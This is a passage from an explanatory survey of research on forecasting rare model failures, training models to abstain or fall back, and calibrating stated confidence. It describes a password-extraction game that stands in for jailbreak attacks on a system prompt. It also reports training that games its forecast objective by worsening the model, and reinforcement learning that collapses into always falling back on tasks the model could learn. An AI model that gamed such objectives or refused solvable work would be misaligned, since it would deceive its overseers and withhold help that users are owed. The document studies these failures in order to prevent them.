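A more serious problem is that training can make a forecast come true by making the model worse. If the forecast risk is 19% and the actual risk is 90%, training can lower the actual risk, or it can raise the risk on the test prompts until the forecast reaches 90%. To prevent the second outcome, Schwarzer and Niekum use a *mask*, which lets a score influence the model only when doing so would lower that score. The mask can still fail because all prompts share the same model, so a change that lowers one score may raise another.

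### Passwords and traps

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on a password game, a harmless stand-in for attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. The model's instructions contain a secret password that it must never reveal, and each prompt is an attempt to extract the password. The risk is the probability that the reply's first token is the password. About one prompt in 300 is a much stronger attack, optimised by software against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 33 passwords and evaluated it on seven others.

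They also trained an agent to cross a small grid to a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about one in 650 has many. In this task, the risk is *regret*, the reward the agent loses compared with taking the best possible route.

In both settings they compared forecastability training with direct risk minimisation, which lowers the risk scores without using the forecast. They also tried calibration, a linear correction to the forecasts that leaves the model unchanged. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and layouts.

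| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct risk minimisation | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct risk minimisation and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the average squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.070, measured in orders of magnitude. The typical miss was a factor of nearly 60 before training and less than 2 after it.

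The improvement is less useful than it sounds, because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, it hardly matters whether a forecast is off by a factor of 2 or 60. Direct risk minimisation lowered the leak probability by about as much, so a developer who wanted only to prevent leaks could have used either method.

Forecastability training did less damage to the model's other behavior than direct risk minimisation did. Schwarzer and Niekum gave the models 16 ordinary prompts. The original model answered 15 normally, the models trained for forecastability answered 14 to 16, and the models trained by direct risk minimisation answered 0 to 9. This is only a rough check on capability, since a fluent reply can still be wrong.

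The agent became more capable in the grid. Its average reward on ordinary layouts rose by 27%, and its worst regret fell to less than a third of its original value. The trade-off proof doesn't rule this out, because the agent started well short of the optimum. Training directly for reward also improved the agent by 18%.

That result relied on exact risk scores, which are available only because the grid is so simple. When the researchers estimated each score from sampled runs, the effect on reward depended on how many runs they used. With 16 runs per layout, average reward rose from about 0.76 to 0.91. With one run it fell to 0.16, so few people would want to use that agent, even though the squared error in forecasting its behavior was 6.5 times smaller than for the original.

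Results were less consistent with larger language models. In a first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model, the squared error fell only by a factor of 1.44. The original model leaked the password so readily that many test prompts were already close to the maximum risk, which made the forecasts fairly accurate before training. Training had also been too short. With stricter instructions and new attacks, the average improvement was at least 131-fold at each of four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but it varied widely between runs, from 6-fold to 224-fold at 8 billion.

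### Accurate forecasts of worse models

An early version of the password experiment shows why the mask and the random splits matter. The table gives leak probabilities for the riskiest new prompt, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| Split | Mask | Squared error before | After | Highest leak probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 2.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Fixed | Yes | 2.9 | 6.36 | 0.10 | about 10⁻¹² |
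| New at every step | Yes | 3.08 | 0.070 | 0.07 | about 10⁻⁴¹ |

Without the mask, the forecasts became much more accurate, but the worst prompt became about five times as likely to extract the password. With the mask and a fixed split, the model became far safer but harder to forecast. Only the version with the mask and a varying split became both safer and easier to forecast. That version also trained for longer and differed in some smaller details, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either feature.

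A less obvious failure occurred in Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts. They trained models at four sizes, and the forecast error fell in all twelve runs, but the models had stopped giving usable replies. The models were almost certain to begin a reply to an ordinary prompt with asterisks, and most of the sampled replies contained little else. The researchers don't count these runs as evidence that the method works.

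This happened because the penalty for changing the model and the risk score applied to different tokens. Qwen3 models can reason before they reply. The penalty applied to the first token of that reasoning, while the risk score applied to the first token of a reply without reasoning. Training could therefore ruin the reply and incur almost no penalty. The medical model that answered "Yes" to every question after consistency training had also become predictable and useless.

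A forecast can also have a small error for a trivial reason, so the error, like a Brier score, means little until it is compared with that of a constant guess. With the stricter instructions, the new attacks were so effective that, for most passwords, at least one prompt extracted the password from the original model almost every time. Always forecasting certain failure would have given a squared error of only 0.009 for the original 4-billion-parameter model. The trained model's error was 0.113.

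### Lower risk or a better-shaped tail

Forecasts can improve because the worst inputs become less risky, because the highest scores move closer together, or because those scores line up better. Comparing forecastability training with direct risk minimisation helps to separate these effects. In the password game, both methods reduced the highest risk by about the same amount, but the forecast error fell about 60-fold with forecastability training and less than 6-fold with direct risk minimisation. Lower risk alone therefore explains little of the gain. In the grid, lower risk may explain nearly all of the gain, because direct training for reward improved the forecast just as much. Forecastability training did better there only after calibration, which suggests that its remaining errors were more regular and so easier to correct.

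Bringing the highest scores closer together makes forecasting easier, because a small test represents the riskiest prompts well when they all carry nearly the same risk. This helps an observer as much as any other improvement would, but it requires a large change to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore developed *minimal-change training* for developers who want better forecasts of roughly the same model. It replaces the mask with an anchor, which penalises any rise in a score above its original value but lets a score that training has lowered return to that value. A second penalty limits changes to how spread out the highest scores are, which leaves straightening the tail as the main way to improve the forecast.

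To see how much of each gain came from straightening, they rescaled the trained model's scores until the highest were about as spread out as those in a straightened version of the original tail, then measured the error again. In the table, a figure below 1 means the forecast was worse than before training.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Fall in squared error | The same after rescaling | Fall in highest risk (orders of magnitude) |
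|---|---|---|---|
| Password game, mask | 185-fold | 0.20 | 44.5 |
| Password game, minimal change | 4.4-fold | 3.45 | 2.6 |
| Toxic WildChat prompts, mask | 6.4-fold | 0.18 | 45.9 |
| Toxic WildChat prompts, minimal change | 3.2-fold | 3.18 | 1.7 |

By this measure, all of the mask's improvement came from narrowing the spread of the scores, while most of minimal-change training's came from a straighter tail. A different rescaling would give different figures, so Schwarzer and Niekum treat the measure as a diagnostic. Even a perfectly straight tail would have scored only 4.7 in the password game and 6.2 on WildChat, because the noise from a small test would remain. Fitting the line to more scores from a larger test would allow a larger improvement.

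The WildChat result is the best evidence that the method can work on prompts not constructed for the purpose. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The gain is modest, though. Squared error fell 3.2-fold, which means the typical miss, in orders of magnitude, shrank by a little under half.

### What the forecasts leave out

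All the language-model results depend on a risk score that covers a single token. A model could lower its score by revealing the password later in its reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of the 4-billion-parameter model and searched them for the password. The original model leaked it in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The versions trained with forecastability training and direct risk minimisation did not leak it in any of the sampled replies. A single token would not be an adequate measure of most real harms, such as bad medical advice.

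The improvement carried over to forecasting methods that training did not use. In the password game with stricter instructions, the researchers refitted the tail in five other ways, and the squared error still fell by factors of 153 to 632 in the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models. All five are statistical methods that extrapolate from the same highest scores. No people made forecasts in these experiments, so the results don't show whether users would find the trained models' failures easier to foresee.

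Forecastability training can also work when the test differs from deployment, if the developer knows how they will differ. When the tests contained only the mildest kind of attack and deployment contained the others, the squared error before this training rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on sets split in the same way reduced it about 59-fold, nearly the same improvement as when the tests and deployment matched. But this required samples of the stronger attacks, which a developer can't get for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

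To train the model, a developer has to score deployment-sized sets of inputs, which a forecast from a small test is meant to avoid. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the method to be worthwhile mainly when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, for example as new sets of tasks arrive after release.

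## Training a model to abstain or fall back when it would fail

Forecasts of rare failures cover many inputs at once. A model can also help a user with a single question by abstaining when it would probably be wrong. People then don't have to learn when the model tends to fail, but it will also withhold some correct answers.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and abstaining is worth c, which lies between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is q, it earns q on average by answering and c by abstaining. It should therefore answer only if

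q > c

This is *Chow's rule*, from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The 80% threshold in the assembly-line game is an example, with c = 0.8 when the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A developer can apply an abstention rule to most existing classifiers without further training. A classifier usually gives each possible label a probability. In the simplest method, *softmax response*, the classifier abstains if the highest probability is below a threshold.

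*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a classifier might assign 85% probability to both its cat and dog predictions, but be right on 85% of the cat predictions and only 60% of the dog predictions. If c is 0.8, it should answer when it predicts a cat and abstain when it predicts a dog, which a single threshold can't do.

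### The risk-coverage curve

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually leaves fewer mistakes among the answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measure those mistakes by the *selective risk*:

selective risk = wrong answers given / all answers given

The *risk-coverage curve* shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. The model in the earlier example is right on 96% of one half of its tasks and 64% of the other, so its selective risk is 20% if it answers everything and 4% if it answers only the better half.

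The best possible selector ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With such a ranking, a model with 80% accuracy would make no mistakes until it answered more than 80% of inputs. If it answered 90%, about 11% of those answers would be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between real models and this ideal to five sources: partly random outcomes, a model too weak for the task, confidence scores that rank inputs in the wrong order, a small test set, and imperfect training or a change in the data.

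They also find that calibrating the confidence scores after training does little to close the gap. Calibration usually changes the scores without changing their order, so the model abstains on the same inputs at any given coverage. Methods that change the order, such as combining several models or using more of the information inside the network, help more.

### Building abstention into a classifier

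Softmax response uses a network trained to answer every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that a network that is allowed to skip some inputs should specialise in the rest. They compare it to a student who must answer only five of ten exam questions, each on a different topic, and so studies the five easiest topics.

Their network, SelectiveNet, has three outputs. One predicts the label, another decides whether to answer, and the third also predicts the label but serves only for training. If L is the average loss on the inputs that the network chooses to answer, and L′ is the third output's average loss on all inputs, training minimises

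½ [L + 32 · max(0, target coverage − actual coverage)²] + ½ L′

The squared term stops the network from lowering its loss by answering almost nothing. With a target coverage of 80% and an actual coverage of 75%, the term adds 32 × 0.05² = 0.08 to the loss. The third output makes the network learn from every example. Without it, the network would start ignoring some of the data before it had learned useful features, and would tend to specialise in the wrong examples.

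Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a bet on a horse race. The network divides one unit of money among the m possible labels and an extra option, which is to keep the money. A bet on the right label returns o times the stake, and the money kept comes back unchanged. Training maximises the average of

log(o · stake on the right label + money kept)

The payoff o has to be between 1 and m. If it were below 1, even a winning bet would lose money, so the network would never bet. If it were above m, the network could guarantee a profit by betting equally on every label, so it would never hold anything back.

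Between these limits, the network should bet only if the most likely label has a probability above 1/o, so 1/o takes the place of c in Chow's rule. Above that threshold, though, the best stake rises gradually with the probability. If that probability is q and every other label is unlikely, the best stake is (oq − 1)/(o − 1) of the network's money. With o = 2.5, betting starts at a probability of 40%, and at 70% the network should bet half its money. The money it keeps is the signal to abstain, and a developer can choose any coverage after training by moving a threshold on that amount, whereas SelectiveNet needs separate training for each target coverage.

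*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares these methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Its own method also adds a class for abstention and uses the network's predictions during training. The table gives the selective risk.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
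| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

Even softmax response, the simplest method, catches about 62% of the network's mistakes by abstaining on a tenth of the images. But the network would have labelled 58% of the images it abstains on correctly, so every ten abstentions prevent about four errors and lose about six right answers.

Deep Gamblers is more accurate than the ordinary network even when both answer every input, which accounts for part of its lead at lower coverage. Much of the gain from these training methods comes from a better classifier rather than from the learned selector. Results improve at every coverage if a developer ignores the selector and ranks inputs by the classifier's own scores. Liu and colleagues had already argued that the core of their method was the better internal representation their loss produced, not the learned rejection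 score.

A more accurate classifier isn't always better at abstaining. Label smoothing is a common training technique that gives the wrong labels a small share of the target probability. Xia, Laurent and colleagues find in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) that it can raise a network's accuracy while making its confidence a worse guide to its mistakes. They also show that normalising the network's raw scores after training can reverse this effect on confidence.

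### When abstaining hurts some groups

A lower average risk can hide a higher risk for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which models rely on misleading clues. In one, models detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, including some not yet diagnosed or treated.

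Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, answering only half the examples raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a task of identifying hair color in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

Abstaining lowers a model's accuracy on a group of patients when the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 patients right and 60 wrong, and is unsure about 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on those 50, it will be right about 10 of the remaining patients and wrong about 40, so its accuracy on the patients it answers for falls from 40% to 20%. A doctor who had learned to trust the model whenever it gave an answer would be worse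 off with these patients than before.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group if the model was first trained to be about equally accurate on all of them. That training requires the developer to know each example's group, which isn't always possible.

### Why language models guess

Language models often answer when they should abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date each time.

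"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes plausible but false answers partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, then c is 0 in Chow's rule, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. Letting a model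 search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search fails.

They propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence target t in each question, give 0 points for abstaining, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when q is above t. A mistake costs 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Stating the target matters because one model can then be the best at every target, by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. If the target is hidden, a cautious model will win at some penalties and a bold one at others.

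Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with no definite answer, such as those with false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which this training covers. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results may not apply to current systems.

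*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Training might therefore improve abstention without teaching the models anything new about the questions.

### Why a reward for falling back can backfire

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to make this choice itself. It classes each attempt at a task as a success, an error or a *fallback*, which is any safe action taken instead of a risky attempt. On a mathematics problem, the fallback might be to say "I don't know". An agent might undo its changes to a database or hand the task to another model. The reward is 1 for success, c for fallback and 0 for error, as in Chow's rule. Nobody has to label the problems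 that are too hard, because the model learns from its own results.

The standard way to train with such rewards is a *policy gradient*. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that earned more than average more likely. If p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of success, fallback and error, this maximises the expected reward,

p_S + c · p_F

At the start of training, a model might succeed in only 10% of its attempts. If c is 0.4, falling back gives a higher average reward than trying, so training soon teaches the model to fall back. The model then stops practising the task, even though with practice it might have learned to succeed 90% of the time.

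This also becomes very hard to reverse. Arora and colleagues prove that as one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. Suppose c = 0.4 and a model chooses among only three actions, one for each outcome. If it falls back 99% of the time and divides the rest equally between success and error, the gradient pushing it towards success is about 0.003. If it falls back 99.99% of the time, that gradient is about 0.00003.

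They saw this collapse in a maze where an agent could look for a goal or take an open passage to a safe square. With c = 0.4, agents trained with two common policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, chose the safe square every time after a few training steps. When the researchers varied c for RLOO, the agent stopped using the safe square at 0.1, had some success but soon stopped improving at 0.2, and always chose it at 0.3 or more. Rewarding the agent for more varied behavior didn't prevent the collapse.

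### An objective that keeps the model trying

Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, by either succeeding or falling back. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so a model that never succeeds gets the worst possible score, however safe it is. In the example with three actions, the gradient towards success is close to 0.6 at both 99% and 99.99% fallback.

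In practice, the software estimates these probabilities from N attempts at each task, of which N_S succeed and N_F fall back. Before subtracting the average, it credits each attempt as follows:

success: (1 − c)/(N_S + ε) + c/(N_S + N_F + ε)

fallback: c/(N_S + N_F + ε)

error: 0

Each success gets more credit when successes are rarer. The small constant ε keeps the credits from becoming very large when good outcomes are rare. If 32 attempts produce 2 successes, 14 fallbacks and 16 errors, with c = 0.4 and ε = 1, each success gets a credit of 0.224 and each fallback 0.024. A success is then worth more than nine times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the original rewards.

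But if none of the attempts succeeds, the first term has no effect, and training can only move the model from error to fallback. The model can therefore still end up always falling back if it learns from too few attempts at a time to include a rare success. In the maze with c = 0.8, this happened with 16 or 32 attempts at a time, but with 64 the agent still succeeded sometimes.

### Softer than Chow's rule

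The objective doesn't quite ask for the behavior that Chow's rule recommends. Suppose the model's chance of success on a task is fixed at q, and the model attempts the task with probability a. Then p_S = aq and p_E = a(1 − q), so the objective is

(1 − c) log(aq) + c log(1 − a(1 − q))

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

(1 − c)/a = c(1 − q)/(1 − a(1 − q))

which simplifies to a = (1 − c)/(1 − q). A probability can't exceed 1, so the best choice is

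a = min(1, (1 − c)/(1 − q))

Under the log objective, the model should always try when q is at least c, much as under Chow's rule. When q is lower, it should still try some of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it should never try. The table shows the difference for c = 0.8.

| Chance of success if the model tries | Attempts under Chow's rule | Attempts under the log objective | Errors under the log objective |
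|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 0% | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

For every task below the threshold, the error rate is exactly 1 − c. Attempting these tasks some of the time, rather than always falling back, lowers the average reward but lets the model keep practising tasks it might learn to solve. On the task with a 50% chance of success, the average reward is 0.68 at the log objective's optimum, compared with 0.80 for always falling back.

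A trained model can differ from this optimum in either direction. Its reasoning may show whether an attempt is likely to succeed, so its chance of success can change during the attempt. On tasks where it almost never succeeds, most sets of attempts will contain no success, which pushes it towards falling back more often than the formula implies.

### Choosing the level of caution

In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used five values of c from 0 to 0.8 and added a sentence to each problem to match the value used. For c = 0, they told the model to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and for c = 0.8, they wrote "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." A user can therefore choose how cautious the model is by changing the sentence, without retraining. Kalai and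 colleagues proposed a similar approach for tests, but with numbers instead of words.

On recent problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the larger model's error rate was 79.1% at the most optimistic setting and 8.9% at the most cautious. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower at the cautious setting, so it avoided about 23 errors for each correct answer it lost. The model loses coverage at the cautious setting, but it can still attempt every problem when told to be optimistic.

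These figures also imply that at most two-thirds of the cautious model's answers were right. If the optimistic model made errors on 79.1% of the problems, it solved at most 20.9%. The cautious model therefore solved at most 17.8% and answered at most 26.7%. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.8, every answer would have had at least an 80% chance of being right. The model is much safer, but someone who took "quite careful" to mean 80% certain would trust it too much.

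GracefulRL had higher success rates at lower error rates than RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence and has it abstain when that confidence is below a threshold. Ordinary policy gradients did much worse. With c = 0.4, one such method, RLOO, made the smaller model abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% abstention. Arora and colleagues also tried tying the reward for abstaining to the model's current success rate, so that the model wouldn't abstain too readily. The smaller model had almost stopped abstaining after about 260 training steps. The larger one abstained on about 30% of problems at first, then also stopped, and its error rate rose to about 57%.

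The trained models often explain why they abstain. In one example, a model working out how many marbles an urn could hold found that the product of two whole numbers had to be 5/3. It wrote that this was impossible and gave up because it had probably made a mistake. In others, it wrote that it couldn't recall the right technique or that counting the cases would take too long. A user could act on such reasons, for instance by giving the model a calculator. But these are selected examples, and the experiments with hints showed that a model's stated reasons don't always reflect what determined its answer.

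### When caution raises success

Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to play Minesweeper on a 36-cell board with six mines. The model reveals one cell per turn, and each number it uncovers shows how many neighboring cells contain mines. Revealing a mine is an error, and uncovering all 30 safe cells is a success. Running out of turns without hitting a mine counts as a fallback. They trained the model on puzzles with a limit of 8 turns and tested it on 500 new puzzles with a limit of 12.

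| Training | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only for success (c = 0) | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With c = 0.5, the model solved more puzzles and hit fewer mines. Arora and colleagues had chosen boards that can be solved by logic alone, so hitting a mine was always avoidable. The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when it was often unlikely to finish in time and only a gamble might still earn a reward. They suggest that learning to stay safe also led the other models to positions from which the puzzle was easier to finish.

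As in the grid with traps, this gain was possible because ordinary training had stopped well short of the best possible play. A difference of 10 points on 500 puzzles is too large to come from chance in the test alone. But each row seems to come from a single training run, and c = 0.25 did not improve success, so the gain might not recur in every run.

### Questions nobody can answer

The larger mathematics model also became better at recognising unanswerable questions in other fields. Arora and colleagues gave it 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, on subjects including history, medicine and moral dilemmas. They measured its *F₁ score*, which combines the share of its abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The average score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A model of the same size with ordinary instruction training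 scored 0.590.

The gain is smaller than it looks. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62 on this measure if the questions were pooled. The comparison is rough because the reported scores are averages over 20 datasets. On the other hand, this training teaches a model to abstain on questions that are too hard for it, and the benchmark counts that as a mistake when the question has an answer.

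### What a user learns, and when

A user can act on an abstention even without finding a pattern in the model's errors. The cautious model abstains on about three-quarters of AIME problems, so the user knows to look elsewhere for those answers. But the training doesn't give the user a rule for predicting which problems those will be. The user has to submit each one and wait while the model reasons, and so can't plan around its weak points.

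An abstention is also a weaker signal if it varies from one attempt to the next. At the log objective's optimum with c = 0.8, a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem answers it 40% of the time. A user who asked up to three times would get an answer in 78% of cases, but that answer would still have only a 50% chance of being right. A user who ignores the earlier refusals and takes the answer as a sign that the model has become more certain will be misled.

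An agent has to abstain before it does harm. Arora and colleagues didn't test GracefulRL on coding agents or long tasks, and they note that a suitable fallback can be hard to define and may differ greatly between fields. In Minesweeper, the model can always avoid a mine by choosing a cell that is already visible. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them worse off than if it had never started, so its developer would have to work out a safe way to stop at each stage before training could reward the agent for stopping.

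## Training a model to report its own chance of failing

When a model abstains, the user learns only that its chance of success seemed too low. If the model instead answers every question and reports its chance of being right, each user can decide which answers to accept. This works only if the model reports that chance honestly, so the training has to reward honesty.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

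Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right, and the model states a confidence q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. A lower score is better, so the model does best by stating its true chance. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

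Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Some penalties that look just as sensible don't have it. If the penalty were the gap between confidence and outcome, without the square, a model that is right 70% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Training on that penalty would teach the model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

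### Adding confidence to the reward

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, while Kadavath and colleagues measured it from the probability a model gave to "true" when judging an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made stated confidence part of reinforcement learning. Ordinary training of this kind rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. In their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q. The reward is

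c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

The first c in the formula rewards correct answers. Without it, a model could earn a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Under the full formula, an honest model earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right, as in ordinary training. In theory, then, honesty doesn't reduce accuracy. The model states its confidence separately, so it can become more honest without changing its answers.

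Some proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises confident mistakes without limit. A model that honestly reported its chance p of being right would earn p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is below zero when p is between 0 and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the model would do better to fail on purpose at every question it had less than about a 65% chance of getting right.

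The theory describes the best possible model, and training might not reach it. The difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is always 2q, where q is the model's stated confidence that its answer is right. A model that fails at most problems and accurately reports low confidence therefore gains little from an occasional success, which could slow its learning on hard tasks. Damani and colleagues' experiments are a mild test of this, because their model could already solve 40% to 56% of the problems before training.

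### What RLCR achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that newer ones have long overtaken, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and calculated the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning.

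| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: ordinary | RLCR | Calibration error: ordinary | RLCR | AUROC: ordinary | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

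RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy was 2.3 points higher after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. A variant first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the examples made it lose other skills.

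The calibration figures make the model look more informative than it is. On HotpotQA, an observer who gave every answer a 62.1% chance would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21, so its skill over the base rate is only about 0.1. The training taught the model how often it is right, but much less about which answers are wrong. (The ordinary model's stated confidence, with a Brier score of 0.37, was worse than a constant guess.)

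A developer can also estimate confidence without retraining the model. On HotpotQA, the average probability that the ordinary model gave to the tokens of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's, although the probabilities were far too high to use as estimates of accuracy. On mathematics, a second model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.78, also better than RLCR's. Both methods did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar datasets, and the second requires running two large models. But a developer who knows which tasks users will bring, and has enough computing power, may get a useful warning with no loss of capability.

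The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, though the analysis more than doubled the length of its output.

Stated confidence can also raise accuracy. When the RLCR model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote. But the model was still inconsistent. On unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in conflicting answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

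### Newer methods

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training lowered a model's confidence in its wrong answers without making its reasoning less accurate. The paper's analysis of the network suggests that the model had information about its likely errors before this training, and that the training improved how it expressed that information.

Stating confidence in words creates a problem for reinforcement learning, which can reward only the figures a model produces. A model that nearly always states 95% will rarely try 40%, so it has little chance to learn when 40% would be right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to change which figures it tends to produce. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Beyond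 Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes taking a numerical confidence directly from the network, so that training can adjust it by following a gradient.

These methods suit questions with one answer that software can check. A long answer may mix true and false statements, so a single confidence figure for the whole answer is of little use. LoVeC, a method cited in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to improve stated confidence in long-form text. The developer of an agent would also have to decide what the figure refers to, since an agent can take several wrong steps and still finish the task.

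### How people read a model's confidence

People also have to interpret the model's confidence correctly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated the models' internal confidence from token probabilities but didn't show it to participants.

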